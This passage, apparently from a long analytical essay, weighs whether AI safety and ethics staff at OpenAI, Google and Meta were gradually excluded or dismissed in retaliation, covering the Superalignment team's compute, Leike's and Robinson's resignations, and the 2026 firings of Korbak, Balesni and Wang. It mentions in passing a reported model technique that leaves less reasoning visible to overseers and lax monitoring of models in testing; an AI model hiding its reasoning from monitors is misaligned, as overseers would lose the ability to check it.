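| Dated drafts | The rating fell after the report, with no new work to explain it | The manager had written a low rating before learning of the report |
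| Peer comments | The manager sought out people on the other side of the dispute | People unaware of the report gave specific, similar examples |
| Calibration notes | The person she criticised proposed the lower rating, or nobody gave a reason | The notes compare her work with others' by the same standard |
| Comparable colleagues | People with similar results who had reported nothing got better ratings | People with similar results got the same rating |
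| Improvement plan | The targets depended on hostile colleagues, or changed once she met them | She could meet the targets, and the manager helped her |

Dated drafts of the review are probably the most useful evidence, because a manager can't retaliate for a concern they haven't heard yet. The file's edit history is better evidence of when a draft was written than the date typed at the top. But the draft has to predate the concern that annoyed the manager, which may not be the latest one.

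Missing calibration notes are harder to interpret. The University of Colorado Boulder advises managers to record the reason for every change of rating. An unexplained change is more suspicious if managers normally follow such a rule. Otherwise, it may only mean that nobody took notes.

Several signs are stronger evidence than one only if they are reasonably independent. A critical peer comment, a lower rating at calibration and a harsh improvement plan may all stem from a single conversation with the manager of the delayed launch. Courts have their own tests for deciding whether an employer's stated reason is a pretext, and a lawsuit can force a company to hand over drafts and other people's ratings. Without those records, a dismissed researcher may have only her own reviews, and outsiders will struggle to estimate the likelihood of retaliation any better than from how often it happens in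 general.

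## Evidence of isolation and poor reviews inside AI companies

Outsiders can't read safety researchers' performance reviews, so public evidence of gradual exclusion at AI companies comes mostly from resignation statements, anonymous interviews and lawsuits. Much of it concerns OpenAI, where insiders say leaders denied a safety team the resources they had promised it. Far less of it describes how colleagues treated any one person. The closest public example of alleged retaliation through poor reviews comes from a WhatsApp manager who worked on security, not AI safety.

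### Withheld computing power

Safety researchers need computing power to train and test models. A team without enough can still write papers, but has to give up its larger experiments. Denying a researcher computing power can therefore resemble one of the acts on Leymann's list: giving someone meaningless work or none.

In July 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, which would look for ways to control AI systems smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with the researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six people familiar with the team, who said it never got close to that amount. They said that leaders routinely turned down the team's requests for extra capacity between OpenAI's quarterly reviews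 of its computing budget. OpenAI and the two executives whom the sources named as involved in the refusals did not respond to Kahn's questions.

The promise was vague. One source said nobody had told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the rest in the final year. The team lasted less than a year, so under the last interpretation OpenAI could have given it very little without falling behind schedule. But once OpenAI disbanded the team, it could no longer provide the rest.

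When the shortage began matters more for judging whether it was retaliation. In November 2023 Sutskever, who sat on OpenAI's board, voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's access to computing power got worse after this. Another disagreed, saying the team had the problem from the start. If so, the original shortage can't have been punishment for the vote, although leaders could still have made it worse afterwards.

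The sources also gave a less sinister reason things might have got worse. Sutskever never returned to work after the vote, and nobody else on the team had enough influence to win its share. A team that loses its best advocate will probably get less even if nobody wants to punish it. Records of what every research team requested and received would help show whether this team was singled out, because a general chip shortage would have affected the others too. OpenAI has not published them.

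### Lost arguments and ignored warnings

Leike resigned in May 2024, two days after Sutskever's departure. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months. In *Another OpenAI researcher quits*, Nolan (2025) also quotes him as saying that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities for quite some time before they reached a "breaking point". Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that they were grateful to Leike and that the company needed to keep improving its safety work. They took this to mean concentrating on testing models under development, with much less emphasis on theories about how to control future ones.

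The two sides seem to have disagreed about which research was worth funding, and Leike lost. He may have been right, but losing an argument about budgets is not mobbing. In the statements that Kahn and Nolan quote, he doesn't complain that colleagues avoided him or that managers attacked his work. He ended by urging OpenAI's employees to change its culture and told them "I am counting on you" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). Someone whose colleagues had shunned him for months would be less likely to write that. But a few executives could still have shut him out of decisions while he stayed on good terms with most of the staff.

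Sutskever's last months at OpenAI look more like the isolation of one person. Some reports said he led the team remotely after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman, but Kahn's sources said he had no access to its work and no part in directing it. This lasted almost six months. None of these reports establishes whether executives kept him away, he chose to stay away, or the two sides agreed on it. Even if executives deliberately excluded him, they may have been responding to his vote to remove Altman rather than to any warning about a model.

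Other safety staff have described pressure without saying who applied it. When Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher, resigned from Anthropic in February 2026, he wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most", according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*. The article includes no reply from Anthropic. Sharma could have meant pressure from hostile managers, commercial deadlines or his own ambitions.

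David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and published an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that OpenAI's practice of releasing products and fixing problems as they appear "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants, with backup systems to catch human errors, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). A week later he repeated on NPR that the culture was broken (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

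Robinson seems to use "culture" to mean how carefully the company works. Press accounts of his essay mention a rush from one launch to the next, but no campaign against him. He had worked at the company for three and a half years and described himself as one of its longest-serving employees, so there is little reason to think managers had been trying to push him out for long. Bot Mutiny also notes that TechCrunch reported no connection between his resignation and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers at about the same time.

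OpenAI has acted on some safety concerns. The News International reports that in the weeks around Robinson's resignation, the company cancelled its latest model because of safety problems found in testing and stopped training its most advanced ones. These decisions are weak evidence of how its leaders treat the people who raise concerns, since managers can follow a researcher's advice and still resent her for years.

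### Disbanded teams and departing staff

After Sutskever and Leike left, OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members of the Superalignment team that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs in the company. In February 2026 it also dissolved its seven-person mission alignment team, which it had created in 2024 to help ensure that very capable AI would benefit humanity. Tech Brew reports that the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, said its research was "wrapping up" and took the new title of chief futurist.

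According to the 2024 Platformer commentary *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, technology companies such as Meta, Google and Twitter have gone through a similar cycle. A company hires idealistic people to build safeguards, then executives lose interest and gradually cut the team's funding. Some team members protest in public. The company then dissolves the team in a reorganisation and says that its work is now everyone's responsibility.

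The Superalignment team's history fits this fairly well, although Leike's criticism and the end of the team came so close together that one may not have caused the other. The mission alignment team's history fits less well. Tech Brew doesn't mention a cut in the team's resources or a protest by its members, and Achiam stayed at the company. There is also no report that he objected to his new role or had too little to do in it.

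Many safety staff also left voluntarily. Fortune (2024) lists eight departures by that August in addition to Sutskever's and Leike's, including that of the co-founder John Schulman. Nolan writes that Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, estimated that nearly half of the employees who once focused on the long-term risks of AI had left. Kokotajlo said he quit because he had gradually lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle very capable AI responsibly.

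Departures on this scale suggest serious discontent, though it would be useful to compare them with the share of OpenAI's other researchers who left in the same period. They are weak evidence of mobbing, because a target is typically alone among hostile or frightened colleagues, while people who lose trust in their leaders together still have each other. Kokotajlo's explanation is consistent with his leaving because the disagreement had become too deep.

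### Why a starved team is not a mobbed person

A quarterly budget decision is far too infrequent to meet Leymann's weekly minimum. Leaders may have refused the Superalignment team's extra requests much more often, but no published account gives the number. More importantly, each member had about 24 colleagues with the same grievance, while Leif, the repairman, had none at his factory. The team's members could compare experiences, complain together and confirm one another's memory of what the company had promised.

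Treatment counts as mobbing only if it singles someone out. Suppose leaders refuse a safety team's request for more chips, and one researcher complains to the board. The refusal affects the whole team, but she could become a target if her manager then divides the existing chips among everyone else and product staff stop answering her messages.

Reassignment might increase this risk. A researcher who joins a product team after years of criticising its launches loses her old team's support, and some of her new colleagues may resent her. It would therefore be useful to know how the reassigned members of the Superalignment team fared in their new jobs, but reporters mostly followed those who left.

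Leaders could also withhold resources from a team to get rid of the person in charge, which would fit Harper's account. What happens to the team after that person leaves is a rough test of this motive. If OpenAI's leaders only wanted to remove Leike or Sutskever, they could have kept the team and appointed someone they preferred. They broke it up instead, which suggests that they disagreed with its research programme or wanted to organise the work differently. But they might also have disbanded it because its members were loyal to the two men.

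### Attaullah Baig's reviews at WhatsApp

Attaullah Baig, who worked on security at WhatsApp, sued its owner, Meta, in September 2025. He alleges that managers gave him poor reviews and eventually dismissed him for reporting that users' data was unsafe. Like AI safety researchers, he was finding faults in a product that other people in the company were responsible for, although the dispute isn't about AI.

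Baig joined WhatsApp in September 2021. He says he soon discovered that about 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to users' data and could copy it without leaving a trace. CyberScoop's *Former WhatsApp security manager sues company for privacy violations, professional retaliation* reports his allegation that his supervisor told him he was "not performing well" three days after he first disclosed his concerns. He says this was his first negative feedback, and that the same supervisor had praised his focus and clarity three months earlier. He also says that the supervisor lowered his rating to "Needs Support" in September 2022, and that later ratings specifically cited his security complaints as a reason for marking him down.

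Such a sentence in a review would be unusually direct evidence, because a manager who retaliates has good reason not to write down the motive. The exact wording would matter a great deal. A manager who objects that an employee keeps raising a problem is punishing the employee for reporting it, but one who objects that the reports are inaccurate or badly argued may be making a fair criticism, since writing them is part of the employee's job.

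Baig wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in January 2024, reported the company to the Securities and Exchange Commission that November, and told Zuckerberg about that report in December. In February 2025, Meta told him he would be among those it was laying off for poor performance. CyberScoop and Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing* (2025) report that the two sides disagree about nearly everything else.

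| Disputed point | Baig's side | Meta's side |
|---|---|---|
| His position | Head of security; his lawyer supplied emails in which Meta employees called him that | A software engineering manager, with several directors above him |
| Why he lost his job | The result of years of threats from bosses over his reports | Poor performance, followed by "distorted claims" in public |
| His complaint to the Labor Department | More than 180 days had passed without a final decision, so he could go to court | The department had dismissed it |

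OSHA, part of the Labor Department, dismissed Baig's complaint, according to letters Meta gave to CyberScoop. Its investigators doubted that the law protected his reports. They also saw no likely link between the reports and his treatment, mainly because Meta had repeatedly raised concerns about his performance or behaviour in between. They based this on documents Baig had provided.

This finding weakens his case but doesn't settle it, because Baig says the criticism of his performance was retaliation. OSHA's reasoning is sound if his supervisor would have criticised him anyway. But if the supervisor made up the criticism because of the reports, it is part of how the reports led to his dismissal. The three-day gap is therefore the most important detail in his account. A dated criticism from before his first report would badly damage that account, and the same complaints from several supervisors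 with no stake in WhatsApp's security would also count against him.

Baig has also lost in court so far, though on grounds that do not depend on whether his reviews were fair. In March 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler dismissed the suit but left him free to file a new version, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader's Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026). Baig had relied on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects employees of public companies who report certain kinds of fraud. The judge found that he had not plausibly alleged a reasonable belief that he was reporting such fraud (Li, 2026). Law360's *Baig v. Meta Platforms, Inc. et al* adds that his reports did not concern internal accounting controls.

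Baig is now on the fourth version of his complaint. Meta has asked the judge to dismiss it permanently, according to Law360's *Meta Wants Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Suit Axed For Good*. Meta argues that the complaint repeats theories the court has already rejected and still doesn't show that the managers responsible knew about the reports he says the law protects. No ruling had been reported by early December 2026.

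If everything Baig alleges is true, more than one superior bullied him for more than two years, and Meta dismissed him soon after he went to the SEC. That would only partly resemble mobbing, because press accounts of his complaint don't describe gossip or shunning by colleagues. It would also count against the idea that American companies always get rid of unwelcome employees quickly. But Meta's version also explains the long record, since an employee whose work had been poor since 2022 could easily have received years of criticism before a round of layoffs.

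### When each side accuses the other

Satrajit Chatterjee's dispute with Google shows how hard it can be to tell who the target is. In 2021, Google researchers led by Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie published a paper in *Nature* on using AI to lay out computer chips. Chatterjee, another Google researcher, led a group that challenged its claims. *The New York Times* reported in May 2022 that Google had refused to publish the group's rebuttal and had dismissed him that March. Google said it had dismissed him "with cause", that it stood by the *Nature* paper and that the rebuttal did not meet its standards. Goldie accused him of waging a misinformation campaign against her and Mirhoseini for more than two years. Chatterjee later sued, alleging that Google had retaliated against him for objecting to claims he believed were fraudulent.

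Chatterjee says Google dismissed him for reporting misconduct, which would be quick retaliation. Goldie says she and Mirhoseini were the ones under attack, and the period she describes would meet Leymann's six-month minimum for mobbing. Harper warns that an organisation can use such an accusation to remove a critic, but a critic can also harass people. Knowing whether the *Nature* paper was right wouldn't settle the matter, because someone can be correct about a paper and still treat its authors badly. This dispute concerned chip design, so it too is only indirect evidence about safety staff.

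### Why the lack of reports proves little

No AI safety researcher quoted in the press reports on these cases says that colleagues stopped speaking to them, and no well-known survey of safety staff covers shunning. Shunning may be rare, but outsiders might hear very little about it even if it were fairly common.

Shunning leaves few traces, because not inviting someone to a meeting creates no record. Poor reviews are documented, but the company holds most of the records. A researcher who published her own review would reveal her low rating to future employers.

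Employees may also be afraid to talk, or contracts may forbid it. Kahn's sources insisted on anonymity for fear of losing their jobs, their shares or both. In June 2024, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns. Platformer observed that the signatories offered few details. Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in *The New York Times* was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. The signatories may have said so little because of the agreements or because they had little to reveal. OpenAI replied that it agreed on the need for rigorous debate and was removing some of the stricter terms from its agreements. It also set up an anonymous hotline for concerns.

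The absence of public reports is weaker evidence against mobbing if a real case would be likely to stay hidden. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a particular company has mobbed at least one safety researcher. Hearing nothing should lower that estimate to about 26% if such a case would stay hidden 80% of the time, and to about 8% if it would stay hidden 20% of the time.

The silence of well-known critics about any mistreatment by colleagues is probably more informative than that of other staff. Leike and Robinson had already criticized OpenAI in public, so they had less reason to hide it. They might still have left it out to keep attention on the dangers of AI. A junior researcher who left without a statement could have had any kind of experience.

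An anonymous survey would be much more useful than further resignation letters. It could ask researchers in several departments how often colleagues ignored them or left them out of meetings, and whether this began before or after they raised a concern. It would need to include former employees and staff who don't work on safety. People who aren't targets of mobbing are sometimes ignored too, so a few reports from safety staff would mean little without a comparison.

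## Safety staff dismissed after accusations or investigations

Between December 2020 and October 2026, at least eight people who had worked on AI safety or ethics lost their jobs at Google or OpenAI in disputes that became public. Dismissals are easier to study than shunning because both sides usually agree that the employment ended and roughly when, although they disagree about why.

### Korbak, Balesni and Wang at OpenAI

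Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang don't attribute their firing by OpenAI to any one warning. *The Wall Street Journal* described them as lobbying inside the company for AI systems that people inside and outside it can inspect, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). Much of this was part of their ordinary work. Balesni, for example, was trying to get several AI companies to commit to keeping their models monitorable, and says he discussed this with board members and top executives.

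The trouble seems to have started with an article in The Information. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the article, published on 1 September 2026, was about a technique behind OpenAI's new Astra model. The technique reportedly improves the model's performance but leaves less of its reasoning for people to see. OpenAI suspected a leak and began looking for the source.

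Later that month, according to the *Journal*, OpenAI's security team called the three researchers into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones, then to show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked at Redwood Research, one of the two groups that had examined the Hugging Face attack. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that the security team found their chats with Greenblatt used disappearing messages, which Signal deletes after a set time. Free Press Journal attributes such chats to only some of the three. It is unclear whether the researchers could have refused to unlock their phones without losing their jobs.

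Using disappearing messages is weak evidence of leaking. Someone passing on model designs would probably use them, but so would many people who like their chats to stay private. If nine in ten leakers and six in ten other safety researchers use them, learning that someone with a 10% chance of being the leaker does so would raise that chance only to about 14%. The researchers can't use the deleted messages to clear themselves either, since nobody else can now check what they wrote.

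OpenAI dismissed all three on 1 October, according to Free Press Journal. Korbak says the company's head of safety told him in a meeting that they no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out of the building. The table lists the reason each researcher says OpenAI gave, and the researcher's response. It draws on posts that NPR and Forlini quote and on the open letter by Korbak and colleagues.

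| Researcher | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still writing |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking | He never shared the company's intellectual property, removed sensitive details from materials and kept his managers informed |
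| Wang | She had accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked; she opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |

They also deny being the source of The Information's article, which they say undermined their work on getting companies to agree on limits for models that are hard to monitor. Their argument is plausible but not decisive, because someone worried about such a model might also have thought publicity would help.

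### What OpenAI has said

OpenAI's public explanation has been consistent but general. On 1 October it said that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures, "breaking the trust essential to our work". On 9 October it said that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and told NPR that the three had violated its policies more than once. OpenAI did not name a document, a date or a rule in any of these statements.

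Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) quotes a version of OpenAI's first statement that already mentioned "accessing" information as well as handling it. So the complaint about Wang's access to the executive's email was probably part of the case from the start. This consistency counts slightly in OpenAI's favour, since a change of story can suggest a pretext.

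The first press reports, such as *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026), said that all three had allegedly given confidential information to an outside safety organisation, but Wang says OpenAI's reason for dismissing her was the email. Either OpenAI suspected her of something else and didn't tell her, or the early reports wrongly treated the three cases as one.

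Accounts also differ on the role of METR. Korbak says that his communication with METR was the only reason OpenAI gave him. According to Forlini, OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. But OpenAI told NPR, in NPR's paraphrase, that the mishandling "went beyond" the researchers' work with an outside evaluation group, which suggests that this work was at least part of the problem. METR declined to comment.

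Korbak also says that OpenAI put nothing in writing and gave him no details of what he had said to METR or when. Describing leaked information in public would spread it further, but that is no reason to withhold details in a private conversation with Korbak, who already knew what he had told METR. However, American employers often say little when they dismiss someone, because anything they say may be used in a lawsuit. A company might therefore give no explanation either to hide its motive or because its lawyers are cautious.

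On 7 October, a research leader at OpenAI told staff in a memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns", and strongly agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' letter. A company that had retaliated would probably say the same, so the memo is weak evidence. OpenAI's later conduct would be stronger evidence. The three fear that OpenAI will use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR. On 12 September, Sam Altman had promised independent evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. If METR gets that access, it will be harder to believe that OpenAI dismissed METR's main contact at the company to keep outsiders away.

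### Why a long campaign is unlikely

The best evidence against mobbing is the dismissed researchers' own account. Korbak and colleagues write that until the week of their dismissal, staff could raise safety concerns and disagree openly, and that OpenAI encouraged them to draw on outside experts. They say they are "immensely proud" to have been part of the team. They object that the dismissals were sudden and that they lost their jobs in October for conduct OpenAI had treated as normal in September.

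OpenAI had also trusted them with sensitive work until shortly before their dismissals. Korbak was METR's contact for the Hugging Face investigation, and METR published its report in late August, according to Chan. Managers who were gradually excluding him probably would not have left him in that role. The article that prompted the search for a leak appeared 30 days before the dismissals, about a sixth of Leymann's six-month minimum for mobbing.

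The three did have reasons to be polite. They addressed the letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies and asked the company to share it widely, and an account of a good culture under threat is more persuasive than a list of old grievances. They also may not have known what others were saying about them. But all three say the official reasons don't explain their dismissals. Months of silence or hostile reviews would have supported that argument, so they had little to gain by leaving such treatment out.

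Wang wrote that the three were not the first people to be "pushed out of OpenAI under suspicious circumstances". She may have been thinking of Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, or Ryan Beiermeister, whom it dismissed in January 2026. If she is right, disagreeing openly before October may have been less safe than the letter implies.

Wang also said people at OpenAI were now hearing "vague rumors" meant to discredit the three. One rumour was about a memo to the board that someone had shared, and the researchers say nobody at OpenAI ever raised this with them. OpenAI disputes their version of events. In Leymann's phases, gossip comes early and helps turn managers against the target. Here, the alleged rumours spread after the dismissals, so they can't have caused them, but they could still damage the researchers' reputations or persuade former colleagues that the company was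 right.

### Telling retaliation from discipline

If mobbing is unlikely, the remaining question is whether OpenAI dismissed the three because of what they had argued for. OpenAI says that its policies were clear. Korbak and colleagues reply that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and that the company was developing its policies "in real time". Someone with access to the relevant documents could in principle settle this dispute. The most useful would be the written rules on outside contacts as they stood in August, with the dates of any changes, and Korbak's messages to METR.

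Balesni says he checked with his managers throughout, so his messages to them would also help. If they knew what he was sharing and approved it, disciplining only him would be hard to explain. If he left out the important parts, OpenAI's account would look much more credible.

How OpenAI treated comparable colleagues would also be useful evidence, but very little about this is public. Nobody outside the company knows how many other employees had to unlock their phones, or whether it found others who had used disappearing messages with outsiders and kept them on. Speaking out does not seem to have been enough on its own to get someone dismissed, since hundreds of colleagues had signed the July letter calling for a slowdown. Unlike most of those signatories, the three had close contact with outside safety groups. That is consistent with retaliation for working with such groups, but people with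 more outside contacts also have more opportunities to break confidentiality rules.

OpenAI may have become stricter about secrecy for reasons unrelated to safety research. Free Press Journal notes that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer whom the authorities accused of bugging an executive meeting room. A company that had just discovered a suspected spy and then seen its model design reported in the press might well panic about leaks. If it then judged the researchers' earlier conduct by a new, stricter standard, the dismissals could be unfair without being retaliation.

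### The letter from House Democrats

On 29 October 2026, twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman about the dismissals. Their letter, which Constantin describes, contained 11 sets of questions to be answered by 13 November. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies, and asked Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information.

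These are the right questions, especially the one about other employees. But the letter is not independent evidence of retaliation, because the lawmakers took their account of the dismissals from the press. They call the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers", which is true in the broad sense that the three had raised dangers internally. The term could also suggest that they revealed secrets to expose wrongdoing, but the researchers say they revealed none.

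Citing *The New York Times*, the lawmakers also write that two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move quickly so the models could launch on time. What happened to those two employees could be a useful comparison. If they kept their jobs and their standing, a specific and embarrassing warning was not enough to get someone dismissed.

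On 31 August, OpenAI had answered an earlier letter from Congressman Greg Casar, but the lawmakers complain that its reply didn't mention those warnings. Casar's office had already published a follow-up in which he called the company's unwillingness to provide information "deeply concerning". Letters from individual members of Congress have no legal force, so OpenAI could decline to answer the lawmakers' letter. By early December 2026, no public reply had appeared and no lawsuit by the three researchers had been reported.

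### Timnit Gebru at Google

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team. In 2020 they and other researchers wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about large language models. The paper argued that training these models uses a great deal of energy and that they absorb prejudice from the internet. It also warned that readers may trust the models' fluent text too much.

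Google approved the paper for submission to a conference, but in November managers told Gebru to withdraw it or remove the names of its Google authors. She asked who had objected and why, and said that if Google wouldn't meet her conditions for staying, she would agree on a date to leave. She also emailed an internal mailing list for women and their allies, telling colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because the documents made no difference. In the same email, she wrote that people who speak up for under-represented groups annoy other leaders, who then don't want to give them good ratings at calibration.

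On 2 December, Google told her that it was accepting her resignation immediately. It said parts of her email to the list were inconsistent with what it expected of a manager. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, told staff that the paper left out recent research on reducing the problems it described. He also said that reviewers had received it only a day before the deadline, although Google required two weeks.

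Gebru replied that she hadn't resigned and that Google had dismissed her. Her supporters at the company said that researchers often submitted papers for review at the last minute. One former colleague wrote that reviewers had checked his own papers for company secrets but never for how well they covered earlier research. The OpenAI case lacks this kind of comparison with how other employees were treated. If Google enforced the rule against Gebru but not against others, the lateness of her paper probably wasn't the real objection to it. However, Google gave her conditions and her email, not lateness, as its reasons for ending her employment, and few other employees can have sent anything similar.

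It is not known who objected to the paper, or whether Google would have let Gebru go so quickly over a less awkward topic. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, apologised to staff a week later for the doubts her departure had raised, but did not say the decision was wrong. The company reviewed how it had handled the matter and changed some procedures, but did not publish its findings.

Gebru's email suggests that she had been in conflict with people at Google for much longer than a few weeks. But her colleagues as a whole had not turned against her. After her dismissal, more than 2,000 Google employees signed a protest, and her own team asked the company to take her back. That support doesn't show how the few people who controlled her ratings and papers had treated her before she was dismissed.

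### Margaret Mitchell at Google

Mitchell publicly criticised Gebru's dismissal and the way Google treated women and minorities. In January 2021, Google locked her out of her work account. Axios reported that she had been using automated scripts to search her messages for evidence that Google had discriminated against Gebru. Google said its security systems had detected someone moving thousands of files out of the company and sharing them with outside accounts.

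About a month later, on 19 February, Google dismissed Mitchell. Google said its review had confirmed several violations of its code of conduct and security policies, including taking confidential business documents and other employees' private data. Mitchell said she had tried to raise concerns about race and sex inequality and to speak up about Gebru.

These accounts don't necessarily conflict. An employee can break the rules by copying files to document discrimination, and her employer can then dismiss her partly for the breach and partly because of what the files might reveal. To separate the two motives, one would need to know what was in the files and how Google treats other employees who copy as many. It would also help to know whether Google was already monitoring her account because of her criticism, since most people break some rule if watched closely enough.

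The month without access shows how hard it is to classify an employer's acts. It kept Mitchell from her work, her messages and most contact with colleagues, which meets a literal definition of shunning. Google would describe it as a routine precaution while investigating a security breach, and a company that really believed someone was removing its files would have to do the same.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner at OpenAI

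Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team and was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. He wrote a memo arguing that OpenAI did too little to protect its models and methods from foreign spies, especially those of the Chinese government. After a serious security incident, he shared it with board members.

According to Aschenbrenner, whose account the blogger thezvi relays in *OpenAI #8*, personnel staff told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive, and officially warned him for sending the memo to the board. He says that in interviews before his dismissal, OpenAI asked him about his views on safety and security, what he had done during the board's attempt to remove Altman, and how loyal the Superalignment team was to the company.

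OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for allegedly leaking confidential information. The Information's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* first reported the dismissal. The company dismissed Pavel Izmailov, who had also spent time on the safety team, on the same grounds. Aschenbrenner said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. OpenAI later told *The New York Times* that Aschenbrenner's security concerns had not led to his departure.

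The alleged questions about loyalty are the most important part of Aschenbrenner's account. A company investigating a leak needs to know what an employee sent and to whom, and his team's loyalty has little bearing on that. Investigators might still ask about loyalty to find out why someone had leaked. Only Aschenbrenner's version of the interviews is public, so it is impossible to tell how much of them concerned the document. It is also not known whether other researchers had shared similar documents without punishment, as would be expected if the practice was as normal as he says.

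His case supports both sides of the argument over the 2026 dismissals. In both cases, OpenAI dismissed safety researchers over contacts with outsiders that the researchers considered part of normal work. This could be a pattern of using confidentiality rules against inconvenient people. But anyone who joined OpenAI's safety staff after April 2024 could have read that it dismisses people for sharing documents with outside researchers, which makes it a little harder to argue that the company's attitude changed without warning in September 2026.

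### Ryan Beiermeister at OpenAI

Beiermeister was OpenAI's vice-president in charge of product policy. She had warned that a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT would harm users and that the company's safeguards against child exploitation were not effective enough. *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026), a press release from the advocacy group Demand Progress, retells this account from the *Journal*'s reporting and presents the case as an example of AI companies ignoring safety warnings for profit.

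OpenAI dismissed Beiermeister in early January 2026, while preparing to launch the new mode. The *Journal*'s sources said the company's stated reason was sex discrimination against a male colleague, according to Newser's *OpenAI Fires VP Who Wasn't on Board With 'Adult Mode'* (2026). She called the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI praised her work and told the *Journal* that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

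Harper warned that organisations can use such accusations to remove someone who has become inconvenient. But employers also receive genuine complaints about executives, and they can't ignore one just because the executive has recently argued for caution.

Almost everything that would help decide between these possibilities is unknown, including what the colleague said Beiermeister had done, who investigated it and whether she had a chance to respond. The most useful fact would be the date of the complaint. If the colleague complained before she opposed adult mode, he can't have been reacting to her opposition, though executives annoyed with her might still have punished her more severely than they would someone else. If he complained shortly afterwards, it would matter whether anyone had encouraged him.

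### The cases against the criteria for mobbing

The table checks each case against the signs of mobbing. "Shown" means both sides accept the fact or the company announced it. "Alleged" means the employee says so, and "contradicted" means the known facts count against it. "Unknown" means the accounts discussed here don't settle it.

| Sign | Korbak, Balesni and Wang | Gebru | Mitchell | Aschenbrenner | Beiermeister |
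|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile acts at least weekly for six months | Contradicted | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Several colleagues taking part | Unknown | Alleged | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Shunning | Contradicted | Contradicted within her own team | Shown, if a locked account counts | Unknown | Unknown |
| Attacks on reputation | Alleged, after dismissal | Alleged, in what Google said about her exit | Unknown | Alleged, in the charge of racism | Alleged, in the charge of discrimination |
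| Poor reviews | Unknown | Alleged, in general terms | Unknown | Alleged, as a formal warning | Unknown |
| Investigation | Shown | Unknown | Shown | Alleged | Unknown |
| Expulsion | Shown | Shown, though Google called it a resignation | Shown | Shown | Shown |

Expulsion is the only sign of mobbing shown in every case, but the other explanations also account for it. The table gives fairly convincing evidence against mobbing at OpenAI in 2026, but it can't rule out mobbing in the other cases because nearly half of its cells are unknown. The sample is also biased, because sudden dismissals are more likely to make the news than slow departures.

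Korbak's and Balesni's dismissals look slightly more like quick retaliation than discipline, mainly because OpenAI apparently didn't tell them what they had done wrong. The timing fits OpenAI's account equally well, since a search for a leak would lead to people who talk to outsiders. Wang's dismissal fits discipline about as well as retaliation. She agrees that she opened a sensitive email, but dismissal is a harsh penalty for a mistake she says she reported within minutes.

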